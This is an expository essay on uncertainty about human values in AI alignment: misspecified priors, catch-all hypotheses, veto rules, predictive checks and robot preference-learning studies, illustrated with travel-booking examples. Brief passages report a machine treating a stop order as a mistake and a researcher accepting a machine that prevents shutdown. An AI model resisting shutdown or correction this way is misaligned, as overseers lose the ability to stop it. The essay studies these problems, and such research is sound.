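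A small weight has more influence when losing all beauty would be a catastrophe under the hypothesis. If we replace y in the true hypothesis with the logarithm of y, which falls without limit as beauty approaches zero, an agent that gives this hypothesis any positive probability will preserve some beauty. At a probability of 1%, it keeps beauty at about 0.17. This supports Armstrong's view that the true utility function can influence a mixture without having most of the weight. The hypothesis must still have some probability, though, because at zero the shape of the function makes no difference.

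A designer who suspects that she has missed something can try to widen the support or restrict what the machine does. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine could hold every missing attribute at its present level, a suitable proxy would rise only when true utility rose. They acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when the missing attributes are numerous and unidentified. They also consider letting people revise the proxy as the world changes. If the proxy always includes the attributes that currently add the most and the least utility for the resources they use, and the machine leaves the others alone, repeated revision leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that this would require people to measure every feature and know how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy.

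Neth suggests the more modest policy of stopping the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse and then trying to construct a better proxy. People could follow this policy without being able to name what they had left out, but they would have to notice the decline in time and distinguish it from changes the machine didn't cause. The machine would also have to stop when told to. If every hypothesis in its prior's support omits beauty, it will calculate that stopping saves nothing of value, and it may treat the order as a mistake unless its designers have built in obedience separately.

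## Whether the set of hypotheses can be made wide enough

Evidence can't restore a hypothesis that the designer left out, so she has good reason to make the prior's support as wide as she can before the machine starts to learn. If she defines people's values suitably, she might even guarantee that the support contains the truth.

### Values defined by a procedure

In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong agreed with Demski that averaging over utility functions requires the closed-world assumption. He satisfies this assumption by defining a person's values as the output of a procedure that combines her many partial preferences, such as wishing she were rich rather than poor, into one utility function. That function is correct by definition. The designer then has to consider a set of functions large enough to be confident that it includes every possible output.

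But there are many possible procedures. Suppose the traveller wishes her holidays were both more adventurous and more restful. One procedure gives these wishes weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and adds the weighted scores. Another uses only the lower of the two scores. If the trek scores 10 for adventure and 0 for rest, and the lake scores 4 and 8, then the trek gets 7 and the lake 5.2 under the first procedure, but the trek gets 0 and the lake 4 under the second. A designer who adopts either procedure can say that her support contains the truth, but the two machines would book different holidays.

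Armstrong's procedure isn't final. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applies it to a simple imaginary agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Adopting it could change the agent's "true" values even if the agent itself stayed the same.

The definition therefore moves the doubt from the list of hypotheses to the normative assumptions built into the procedure. This is some progress, because people can inspect a procedure before they run it, which they can't do with a hypothesis nobody has thought of. But if the procedure includes no questions about loneliness, the omission no longer counts as a missing hypothesis, because the machine treats the defective output as the person's values by definition.

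Demski replied that a designer would probably build a more robust procedure by assuming that the truth might be missing, because she may be unable to use a large enough set of functions, and people don't exactly have utility functions anyway. He added that he hadn't fully absorbed Armstrong's point and might change his mind. Armstrong also gave a partial answer to the complaint that the world is too complicated for any prior. He argued that the definition doesn't need to anticipate every future problem, as long as each one would count as a problem under it when it came up.

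Even with a perfect definition, the machine has to assign probabilities to possible outputs until it has finished running the procedure, and the list of outputs it considers can leave out the correct one.

### Every computable utility function

The largest set of hypotheses that anyone has proposed contains every utility function that a computer program could calculate. Under the simplicity prior described earlier, a true utility function whose shortest program is L bits long starts with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴸ. Some proponents of uncertainty about values think this prior is easy to describe and hard only to compute with. Critics reply that the description is incomplete until someone specifies what the programs take as input and how evidence bears on them.

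| Input to the utility function | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The machine's camera images | A happy traveller and one who is pretending get the same utility if they look the same |
| The machine's model of the world | The support omits anything the model omits, and changes when the model does |
| The complete physical state of the world | Each program has to find the traveller among the atoms and work out whether she is rested |

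A support can contain every computable function of camera images and still leave out the traveller's values, because what she cares about isn't a function of images. The last option avoids this, but it requires much longer programs and an input that no machine can observe.

Evidence can't test a utility function until the designer combines it with a choice model, which predicts what someone with that utility function would do. Shah raised this in the discussion of Michael Cohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023). He thinks it is hard to create a distribution over utility functions that is guaranteed to give the true one a large enough probability to matter. He also regards the choice model as arbitrary and "not a fact about the world", so he sees no way to ensure that it is right. If both problems were somehow solved, he would be content for a machine to maximize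 expected utility, even if it prevented people from shutting it down.

The designer could also include every computable choice model. But then, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, every utility function fits the traveller's behaviour when paired with some choice model, so watching her barely changes the machine's beliefs about what she values. Charlie Steiner makes the related point, in a comment on Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), that in a wide enough family of models, the best predictor of a person will be something like a microscopic simulation of her, which doesn't refer to values. He suggests scoring models on criteria besides prediction, though he says those criteria are still ill-defined.

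A set of hypotheses that includes every program also includes utility functions that reach enormous values. If the nth program has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ and gives some action a utility of 4ⁿ, it adds 2ⁿ to that action's expected utility, and the sum over all programs is infinite. Finite lists have a milder version of this problem. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong warns that a machine with many reward functions will devote its effort to the few that are easy to optimize and not too unlikely. He would rescale all the functions to prevent this, but no general method can find the highest and lowest values that an arbitrary program produces. The designer could admit only programs that produce numbers from 0 to 1, but a program that uses the whole range would then have more influence than one that stays between 0.5 and 0.6.

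No machine can run all these programs. Some never finish, and no general test identifies them. A string of 300 bits is shorter than forty typed characters, yet there are about 10⁹⁰ such strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A working machine would have to search for promising programs and keep a few, and the truth might not be among them, even though the full list is guaranteed to contain it. Cohen said, without much confidence, that he could imagine an efficient algorithm that approximates an agent whose prior includes the truth.

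Unlimited computing power wouldn't help if a person's values can't be represented by a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common measure ranks them. Suppose the traveller prefers neither the trek nor the lake. Adding a free breakfast makes the trek better, but she still prefers neither the improved trek nor the lake. If a utility function represents "prefers neither" as equality, it must give the lake the same utility as the trek both with and without breakfast, which contradicts her preference for the trek with breakfast. A list of every computable utility function would therefore not include one that represents her preferences.

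### A hypothesis for everything else

A designer who can't list every hypothesis can reserve some probability for the hypothesis that all the listed ones are false, which philosophers of science call a *catch-all hypothesis*. Including it is more honest than claiming to be certain that she has thought of everything.

The difficulty comes when the machine has to act. If the catch-all has probability c, and the pᵢ are now the probabilities of the listed hypotheses given that one of them is true, then

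EU(a) = (1 − c) Σᵢ pᵢ uᵢ(a) + c u?(a)

and nothing determines u?(a), the worth of action a if people value something that isn't on the list. The designer could use the same number for every action. That number then makes no difference to which action comes out best, so the assistant makes the same booking whether c is 0.01 or 0.99. For the catch-all to influence the booking, it has to rate some actions above others, and then it is just one more utility function that might be wrong.

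A catch-all hypothesis is more useful for detecting that the other hypotheses fit badly. In the earlier example, a traveller ate wherever her friends were going, and the assistant became sure she was a rest-lover. If the designer adds a catch-all that gives each restaurant a 50% chance every evening, then 100 typical evenings favour it over the rest hypothesis by about 88 to 1. The assistant could then report that none of its accounts of her fits well, but it still couldn't work out which holiday to book.

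A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* proposed something close to a catch-all with utilities. Each ordinary hypothesis would apply only to some kinds of option, and a baseline hypothesis would give every option the average value. The baseline would presumably get little weight for familiar options and a lot for unfamiliar ones. Suppose the ordinary hypotheses put the value of a year on a polar expedition at 100, the average option is worth 5, and the lake is worth 6. If the baseline has 90% of the weight for the expedition, the estimate falls to 14.5, and the assistant still books the expedition. At 99%, the estimate is 5.95, and the assistant books the lake. The baseline can prevent wild bookings, but only if the assistant can estimate how unfamiliar an option is and gives the baseline enough weight.

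In *Defeating Goodhart*, Armstrong tries to say more about the unknown remainder. He writes the machine's goal as W + Δ, where W is the designer's best guess at the true utility function and Δ represents what she knows about how that guess is likely to be wrong. In his example, a robot crosses a grid of squares towards a flag. It loses 1 point for every turn and 100 for running over a baby. If its goal includes nothing else, it avoids the baby but smashes the vases, which people also valued. The designer hasn't labelled every object, but she can tell the robot that people typically value about one object in six, each at a tenth of the value of a baby. The robot then takes a route of nine turns that crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.3.

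The robot can also learn that its designers are overconfident. Suppose people value one object in three. The designers first estimate one in twelve, raise this to one in nine after some valued objects break, and settle on one in six after repeated reminders that they underestimate. The robot learns that this is still too low, raises the estimate to one in three itself, and chooses a route that crushes only one object.

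This improves on an empty catch-all, because the robot protects things nobody told it about. But it works because the designer already knew which kind of thing she might have missed, and the robot saw which breakages people regretted. Armstrong recognizes that a complete solution would need a model large enough to contain every kind of uncertainty people have about their values, including kinds they haven't discovered. For instance, the idea that human value is fragile is fairly recent, and nobody would have put it into Δ earlier. He expects that some uncertainty may not fit in any such model, but hopes the designer can account for enough of it, directly or indirectly.

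### Near misses

Perhaps the prior's support doesn't have to contain the true utility function u if it contains something close. Whether this is enough depends on how we measure closeness. A candidate v is close to u in *prediction* if, under the choice model, the two give similar probabilities to the choices people actually make. It is close in *value* if little is lost by optimizing v instead of u, so that u(best option for u) − u(best option for v) is small.

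If v differs from u by at most ε for every option, optimizing v loses at most 2ε, because v may overstate the value of its own best option by ε and understate the value of u's best option by ε. But evidence about ordinary choices can't establish that v is this close to u for *every* option. A comment on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* says it is hard to limit the loss from perfectly optimizing an approximate reward function, and calls the best known limits "horrible".

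To see how far apart the two measures can be, suppose the assistant is choosing how long a traveller should stay in a seaside cottage. Each of the first 14 days adds 1 to the value of her stay and each later day subtracts 1, so a stay of d days is worth d if d is at most 14, and 28 − d if it is longer. She has only chosen between stays of 14 days or less, but the assistant can book up to a year.

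| Account of her values | Predictions about stays of up to 14 days | Stay it recommends | True worth of that stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | All correct | 14 days | 14 |
| Longer is always better | All correct | 365 days | −337 |
| Ten days is enough, and each day after that subtracts 1 | Wrong about stays longer than 10 days | 10 days | 10 |

The second account predicts as well as the truth does, but optimizing it loses 351. The third makes mistakes about ordinary choices, yet optimizing it loses only 4. If the support contains these two accounts but not the truth, Berk's theorem applies, and watching the traveller makes matters worse. Every time she picks a fortnight over ten days, the assistant becomes more confident that she would like to stay for a year.

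### Vetoes that the other hypotheses outweigh

One advantage of the third account over the second is that it rules out a year in the cottage. In the discussion of *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a commenter used this idea to propose a weaker condition than the closed-world assumption. He argued that the true values don't have to be in the support if, for every option they would veto, some hypothesis in the support would veto it too.

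A veto here means a utility below zero. The true values veto stays of more than 28 days and the "ten days" account vetoes stays of more than 20, so a support with only the two wrong accounts meets the commenter's condition. Demski replied that hypotheses that give a plan a very low utility may be present and "just happen to be out-voted". For example, if the "ten days" account has a probability of 0.2 and "longer is better" has 0.8, a year in the cottage has an expected utility of 223, so the assistant books it despite the "ten days" account's veto.

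For a veto to work, the machine needs a different rule for choosing. The commenter mentioned one that forbids any plan with at least a 5% chance of falling below some threshold, though he disliked having to pick the probability and the threshold. Demski mentioned another that raises the utility under each hypothesis to the power of that hypothesis's probability, then multiplies the results. A plan that scores zero under any hypothesis then scores zero overall, so the machine never completely sacrifices one hypothesis for the others.

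| Probability of "ten days is enough" | Stay booked by averaging | Stay booked under the 5% rule, with a threshold of 0 | Stay booked by multiplying, if vetoed stays count as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 365 days | 20 days | 16 days |
| 0.04 | 365 days | 365 days | 19 days |

Both rules prevent the disaster at first. But as the traveller keeps choosing fortnights, the probability of the "ten days" account falls, and once it drops below 5% the first rule gives no protection. The product still does, and the traveller gets a stay worth 9. Demski expected the product to have problems of its own, and it does. Adding a constant to a hypothesis's utilities changes which options score zero under multiplication, whereas under averaging it doesn't affect the ranking of options. A universal prior creates another problem, because it includes a computable function that gives zero to everything, which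 would reduce every plan's score to zero. The wider the support, the easier it is to meet the veto condition, and the less the condition helps a machine identify which plans to avoid.

The commenter also thought that a single plausible hypothesis with a strong objection would give the machine a reason to ask before acting. That would work for the cottage, because the assistant could ask the traveller whether she wants to stay for a year. Demski was thinking of a later stage, when the machine has learned what it reasonably can from people and several hypotheses remain that the available evidence can't distinguish. Cohen's essay explains why uncertainty gives no protection at that stage. On his account, an agent is cautious because it expects to learn more. An agent that expects to learn nothing more, however uncertain it is, acts just like one that is certain of the mixture.

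Another suggestion was to widen the support at the moment of decision. Before carrying out an unusual plan, the machine would try to construct a hypothesis that fits all the evidence so far and makes the plan a disaster. For a year in the cottage, such a hypothesis is easy to construct and might well be true. The method seems promising for finding omitted hypotheses. But a capable enough machine could construct such a hypothesis against any plan, including a good one, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much probability to give a hypothesis added late.

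### How much weight the truth needs

Now suppose the designer does include the true account of the traveller's values in the support, with weight w. "Longer is always better" has the remaining weight, and the traveller's ordinary choices can't change the odds between the two. Under the mixture, each day beyond a fortnight adds (1 − w) − w, or 1 − 2w, to the trip's expected value. If w is below one half, the assistant therefore books the whole year, as it would if the true account were missing.

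Demski's threshold of one half comes from cases like this. To put the point generally, let every utility run from 0 to 1. One plan is worth 1 under every wrong hypothesis and 0 under the true one, so its expected utility is 1 − w. Another is worth 1 under the true hypothesis and v under each of the wrong ones, for a total of w + (1 − w)v. The machine picks the second plan only if

w / (1 − w) > 1 − v

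When v is 0, this requires a weight above one half. The requirement falls as the hypotheses come to agree about what is good.

| Worth of the truly best plan under the wrong hypotheses (v) | Weight the truth needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |

Demski hoped for this kind of agreement but expected it mainly about familiar plans. Unfamiliar plans are much more numerous, the hypotheses differ more about them, and a machine searching for the highest possible score will often find it among them. In the cottage example, the two accounts' perfect agreement about every stay the traveller has considered does not protect her.

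Armstrong's reply, that steep losses lower the threshold, works in this example. Suppose the traveller really loses 10, not 1, for each day beyond the fortnight. The assistant then books the fortnight if it gives the true hypothesis a weight above 1/11.

That calculation leaves the utilities on their original scales, but Armstrong also advises designers to rescale them. If the designer rescales both accounts so that their values for stays of up to a year run from 0 to 1, the steeper loss shrinks too, and the required weight goes back up to about 0.49. Steep losses still help when the machine can prevent them with few resources. Suppose 1% of the available resources would secure 90% of what matters under the true hypothesis, while the other hypotheses value resources in proportion to their quantity. Even after rescaling, the machine will set aside that 1% if the true hypothesis has a weight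 above about 0.011. So Armstrong's reply is persuasive when a machine is dividing up resources, but much weaker when it faces a single choice between two incompatible futures.

Armstrong describes the same contrast geometrically, by plotting every possible plan according to how well it does under each of two hypotheses. On the outer edge of the plot, the machine can't improve one score without reducing the other. If this edge is rounded, the best plans tend to be compromises, and a small error in the weights makes a small difference. If it is flat, a small error can make the machine switch from one extreme plan to the other.

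### Widening the support in chosen directions

A designer can also ask which errors she is likely to make and include the hypotheses that would correct them. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies a machine that has learned two conflicting reward functions for the same person. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. At least one of these reward functions must be wrong, and if the machine combines the two sets of evidence by Bayes' rule, every hypothesis may end up with a tiny likelihood and the posterior may be meaningless.

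Two sources each provide a reward function that gives a weight to each feature of the world. If errors affect only a few features and occur independently in the two sources, then when the sources disagree about a feature's weight, one of them is probably right. The first criterion is therefore that the prior's support should contain every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other.

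The second criterion is that the support should include all the trade-offs between the two sources. In the paper's example, Alice can fly for $1 in 9 hours, $2 in 5, $6 in 2 or $9 in 1. One source implies that an hour matters nine times as much to her as a dollar, and the other implies the reverse. Suppose a dollar actually matters twice as much to her as an hour, which makes the $2 flight best. An assistant that considers only the two extremes and weights them equally will book that flight, because their average is a moderate trade-off. But if it learns that she prefers the $1 flight to the $9 one, it gives more weight to the extreme on which money matters most. Once it is more than 87.5% sure of this extreme, it books the $1 flight, which is worse for her. With intermediate trade-offs in the support, it could have learned that hers was moderate.

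How wide the support has to be also depends on where the machine will work. A robot that learns to bake in one kitchen and stays there needs only a hypothesis that leads to the right behaviour in that kitchen. In a new kitchen it may have options it never had before, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the distribution then needs to contain the true reward function itself.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a simulated cook to show that widening the set of hypotheses can make an agent too cautious. The cook can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't undo any of these steps. One source gives cake a weight of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1, and the other gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. If the set contains every combination of these weights, one hypothesis is that only pasta is worth making, and the cook should leave the flour alone until it learns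 more. But a cook following either source alone would never make pasta. If the designer trusts the sources on that point, the cook should make dough, which is useful for both cake and toast. None of the seven methods the paper compares both includes all the combinations and always respects what the two sources agree about.

The cautious cook also needed more than a wide support. Its planner penalizes any action that would reduce its later ability to pursue the reward functions in its distribution. If the four combinations are equally likely, cake and toast are each worth 1.5 on average and pasta is worth 1, so a cook that only maximized average reward would use the flour for dough. The hypothesis that only pasta matters would be in its support with a weight of one quarter, but would not change what it did.

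## Checking a prior when the true values are never revealed

A designer has no list of correct answers against which to check the support and weights of her prior. She can see travellers choose restaurants, refuse holidays and complain afterwards, but she never directly observes which hypothesis about their values is true. She can only test what the prior implies about things she can observe, and passing a test is weak evidence for the prior if a bad one would probably have passed too.

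### Simulated travellers and real ones

A prior and a choice model together determine how probable every pattern of behaviour is. In a *prior predictive check*, the designer repeatedly draws a value hypothesis from the prior and uses the choice model to simulate choices under that hypothesis. She then compares the simulated choices with real ones.

Suppose the prior gives novelty a probability of 0.5 and the choice model is the original one, in which novelty-lovers choose the new restaurant 80% of the time and rest-lovers 40%. About 120 of 200 simulated travellers then choose the new restaurant. If only 96 of 200 real travellers choose it, something in the model is almost certainly wrong, because fewer than one in 2,000 simulations would give a number that low.

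But the check doesn't show which part is wrong. Each of these repairs brings the expected number down to 96:

| Repair | Travellers who choose the new restaurant twice running | Probability of novelty after one new restaurant | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the prior to 0.2 | 25.6% | 0.33 | Lake |
| Keep the prior, but assume rest-lovers choose the new restaurant only 16% of the time | 33.3% | 0.83 | Trek |
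| Raise the prior to 0.8 and swap the 80% and the 40% | 25.6% | 0.67 | Trek |

By watching each traveller choose twice, the designer can tell whether the 16% figure is a better fix than the lower prior. But swapping the percentages predicts the same restaurant choices as lowering the prior, so she can't distinguish those two however many choices she watches. The swap assumes that people who want novelty on holiday mostly choose familiar restaurants, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't rule this out.

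Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend checks of this kind against the common view that a Bayesian analysis ends once the posterior is computed. They treat the prior as a modeling assumption that data can discredit and that doesn't have to record anyone's beliefs. They admit, though, that the prior has observable consequences only in combination with the likelihood (here, the choice model).

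They recommend *posterior* predictive checks, which run the simulation after the model has learned from the data. In the earlier example, the traveller ate wherever her friends were going and chose the new restaurant on 45 evenings out of 100. The assistant's odds that she wanted rest reached 4,800 to 1. But in its choice model, someone who wanted rest would choose the new restaurant about 30 times, and would choose it 45 or more times in only about one in a thousand such series. The simulation shows a bad fit that the odds did not, so the designer can see that something is missing without having thought of friends.

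A failed check can also suggest where a model needs revision. Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American elections in which income had the same effect on voting in every state. The model didn't fit when the researchers plotted it against survey data. They let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they had to expand it again.

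Passing a test is stronger evidence for a prior when the test was more likely to catch an error if there was one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this likelihood, roughly, the test's *severity*. Suppose the designer's prior for novelty is 0.5 but the true share is 0.4. Real travellers will then choose the new restaurant 56% of the time instead of the predicted 60%. With 200 travellers and the usual 5% significance threshold, the test misses this error almost 80% of the time. With 2,000, it catches the error about 95% of the time.

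How severe a check is also depends on what the designer compares. Suppose she gives even odds to a traveller being a novelty-lover or a rest-lover, and her choice model has novelty-lovers choosing the new restaurant on 70% of evenings and rest-lovers on 30%. Real travellers, however, all follow their friends and choose it on half of evenings. The overall share is 50% in both the simulation and the data, so the simulation passes a check of the total. It fails a check of individual records, because over 100 evenings each simulated traveller chooses the new restaurant about 30 or 70 times, while each real one chooses it about 50 times.

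Some statisticians think posterior predictive checks are too weak because the model has already been fitted to the data used to test it. Gelman regards his own philosophy as underdeveloped, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019). He and Shalizi warn that even a model that passes every check is open to criticism, partly because models contain quantities that nobody can observe. The utilities in a value prior are quantities of this kind.

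### Scoring predictions that have answers

The designer can also have the assistant state probabilities for events whose outcomes she will learn, such as which restaurant a traveller chooses, or whether the traveller says afterwards that they would book the same holiday again. She can then check whether the assistant is well calibrated.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 48% of travellers choose the new restaurant, an assistant that predicts 48% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, even if it knows nothing about any individual traveller. The squared penalty introduced earlier distinguishes it from a better-informed assistant. Predicting 48% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.250, whereas an assistant that knew which fifth of travellers valued novelty would average 0.224 under the original choice model.

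Despite Dawid's theorem, an agent that updates by Bayes' rule may stay badly calibrated if the truth is outside its prior's support, because updating only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent already has. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* contrasts this with *calibrated learning*, which has to remove any persistent error, even one that no hypothesis explains. Demski's example of calibrated learning is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It has good calibration properties, though in 2019 he knew of no satisfying Bayesian account of it.

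Suppose the assistant predicts how travellers will rate their holidays out of 100, and none of its hypotheses explains why its higher predictions are too high.

| Predicted rating | Holidays so far | Average rating from travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 400 | 54 |
| 75 | 80 | 63 |
| 98 | 0 | |

Updating may not change the next prediction of 75, although a calibrated learner would lower it to 63. Suppose the assistant then compares a polar expedition, for which it predicts 98, with a lake holiday that reliably gets 80. The designer could correct the 98 in three ways that all fit the record. Subtracting the same 12 points as before gives 86, and reducing it by the same proportion gives 82, so the expedition is still better. Drawing a straight line through the two averages she has observed gives 73, which makes the lake holiday better.

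Demski pointed out this difficulty with extreme cases that rarely come up. Calibrated learning guarantees only that estimates become accurate eventually, or at some rate. Sending a few travellers on expeditions would improve the machine's estimates for expeditions, but not for whatever stranger option it found next.

A similar problem arises when a machine works in a new environment. Hong and colleagues explain that they couldn't put any limit on the loss from acting on a slightly wrong reward without knowing where the machine will work, because in some environments a small error in the reward can cause a large difference in results.

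A good score shows that the assistant can predict what people choose and say in cases like those on record. What a traveller says after her holiday is probably better evidence of her values than what she chose beforehand, since she now knows what the holiday was like. But it is still only another answer for the assistant to predict, and the holiday may have changed her values.

### A robot that notices it doesn't understand

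A machine can also check its hypotheses while it works. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes it to correct its path. The robot scores paths by a few features, such as the cup's height above the table, and learns from each push how much weight to give them. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If the push also lowers the cup, a standard learner infers that she wants it lower.

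The new method tests whether the push was an efficient way to bring about the change in the features that the robot knows. If lowering the cup had been her aim, she could have pushed straight down with less force. The robot computes

β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)]

where u is her push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. A high β means that her push was close to the cheapest way of getting that result. The robot converts β into a probability that one of its features explains the push, and learns less from the push when this probability is low. If the probability is zero, it doesn't change its weights at all.

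To calibrate this conversion, the researchers asked 12 people to correct one thing each time: the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. They calculated β with different sets of features in the robot's model. β was significantly higher when the model contained the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

The researchers then compared the new method with the standard one, which treats every push as informative. Twelve participants who had never used the robot performed four tasks with each method, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers measured how far the features of the robot's path were from those of the correct path. This error was significantly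 smaller with the new method when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), and the two methods did equally well when it had the feature (p = 0.9991).

Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but they didn't find the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is expected, because a robot that disregards a push learns nothing from it, right or wrong. It keeps its previous weights, and the test doesn't show that those were correct.

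*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations, in which 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included 19 weightings of three features (efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop). Each weighting was paired with nine values of β, which here measures how well the weighting explains the demonstrations.

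| What people tried to do | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weighting |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | Low confidence in every weighting |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence that people cared about the laptop |
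| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Single demonstrations gave no clear answer, but all 12 together identified the right weighting |

The last two rows show errors in opposite directions. From the new starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a wrong hypothesis explained them well. In the other case, people lowered the cup gradually when the robot's formula called for lowering it at once, so good demonstrations of a feature the robot knew looked poor. Bobu and colleagues say that their method can't tell a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people act. They also expect omissions to be harder to detect with a richer set of hypotheses, since some wrong hypothesis will nearly always explain any one demonstration. Widening the prior's support therefore makes this check less likely to detect that something is still missing. As a remedy,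 they propose using much more data, and more varied data.

More recent work tries to have the robot ask about what it hasn't learned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone who always keeps a coffee cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The demonstrations are equally likely either way, so the robot names the feature and asks for new demonstrations that attend to it. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the true reward significantly better with these requests than with random ones.

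A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), builds the result into the prior. The prior keeps what the robot has learned about features that people taught well, is flat for features they taught badly, and is concentrated near zero for features that a language model judges irrelevant. The robot then shows people pairs of movements and asks them to choose one from each pair. When it could ask only a few questions, this method did up to 30.8% better in simulation than the standard method, which starts from the uncorrected posterior.

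The researchers could measure this improvement because they had set the true weights themselves. Both papers also assume a given list of candidate features, so their methods find features that the robot has learned badly, not ones missing from the list. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes and extends a method for adding a missing feature, in which a person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. The person has to know which feature is missing before demonstrating it.

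### Trying other priors

A designer who can't establish the right weights can use a *sensitivity analysis* to find out whether they matter. She repeats the decision with a range of priors and sees whether the best action changes. Suppose she considers any prior weight from 0.1 to 0.4 reasonable for novelty and keeps the original choice model and utilities. As before, the assistant books the trek only if its posterior for novelty is above 0.6.

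| Prior for novelty | Posterior after one new restaurant | Booking | Posterior after two | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | Lake | 0.31 | Lake |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | Lake | 0.50 | Lake |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | Lake | 0.63 | Trek |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | Lake | 0.73 | Trek |

After one new restaurant, the lake is the better choice under every prior, so she doesn't need to settle which prior is right. After two, the trek is better if the prior is above about 0.27, so she needs to investigate whether the right prior is above or below that. Her expected loss is 1.3 if she books the lake when the right prior is 0.4, and 2.9 if she books the trek when it is 0.1.

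Varying the prior alone can make a decision look more secure than it is. If novelty-lovers actually choose new restaurants 90% of the time and rest-lovers 30%, one new restaurant is stronger evidence, and an assistant with a prior of 0.4 books the trek. The choice of units also matters. If the designer doubles the scale of the rest hypothesis, the trek needs a posterior above 0.75, and the assistant chooses the lake in every row of the table, even after seeing the person choose two new restaurants.

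All four priors also have the same support. If the traveller really cares about company, and the group trek and solitary cabin are worth 10 and 2 to her as before, then choosing the lake, the best option under all four priors after one new restaurant, leaves her 8 worse off. The agreement between the priors shows that the relative weights of novelty and rest don't matter to this decision, but it is no evidence that one of those hypotheses is true.

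The designer can extend the analysis by adding a third hypothesis, that the traveller cares about company, and letting the original two share the remaining probability in the same proportions as before. With a prior of 0.4, giving the new hypothesis a 4% probability is enough to change the booking after one new restaurant, while with a prior of 0.1 it needs about 34%. This tests the decision much better, but she can only do it for omissions she has thought of.

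For weights that no evidence can change, it may be most honest to report the full range of results. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that putting a prior on quantities the data can't identify solves the problem. They prefer methods that report bounds on such quantities and leave the uncertainty visible. But the assistant still has to book something, so the designer needs a rule for choosing when the bounds don't single out one option.

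### Which standard each test bears on

If a prior is correct when it matches the frequencies of values in a population, then predictive checks and calibration scores are direct evidence of whether it is correct. A prior that passes severe tests is probably close to those frequencies, as long as the designer has separate reasons to trust the choice model.

If the standard is the designer's own credences, she should compare the simulation with what she expects before she looks at any data, not with real data. If 60% of simulated travellers choose the new restaurant and she would have bet on 30%, the prior or the choice model doesn't match her beliefs. If real travellers' choices then turn out to be as improbable under her own credences as under the machine's prior, the prior may still have matched her beliefs. A sensitivity analysis can show how precisely she needs to state those beliefs. After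 two new restaurants, for example, she only has to decide whether her prior credence in novelty is above or below 0.27.

No test can reveal the credences of an ideally informed human, because nobody can consult one. A traveller's judgement after her holiday is weak evidence about her idealized values, because she knows more than she did when she booked, but she has learned only about the holiday she took.

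If a fact about each person's mind makes one hypothesis true, the robot's alarm gives evidence about whether the prior's support contains that hypothesis. A persistent bad fit is evidence that the true hypothesis is missing or that the choice model is wrong. A good fit is much weaker evidence that the true hypothesis is included, because a false one can fit just as well.

The tests also can't establish a common scale for the hypotheses if the choice model depends only on how people rank gambles. Bobu and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with their robot, because doubling all its weights and halving β leaves every predicted movement the same. They fixed the overall size of the weights by convention.
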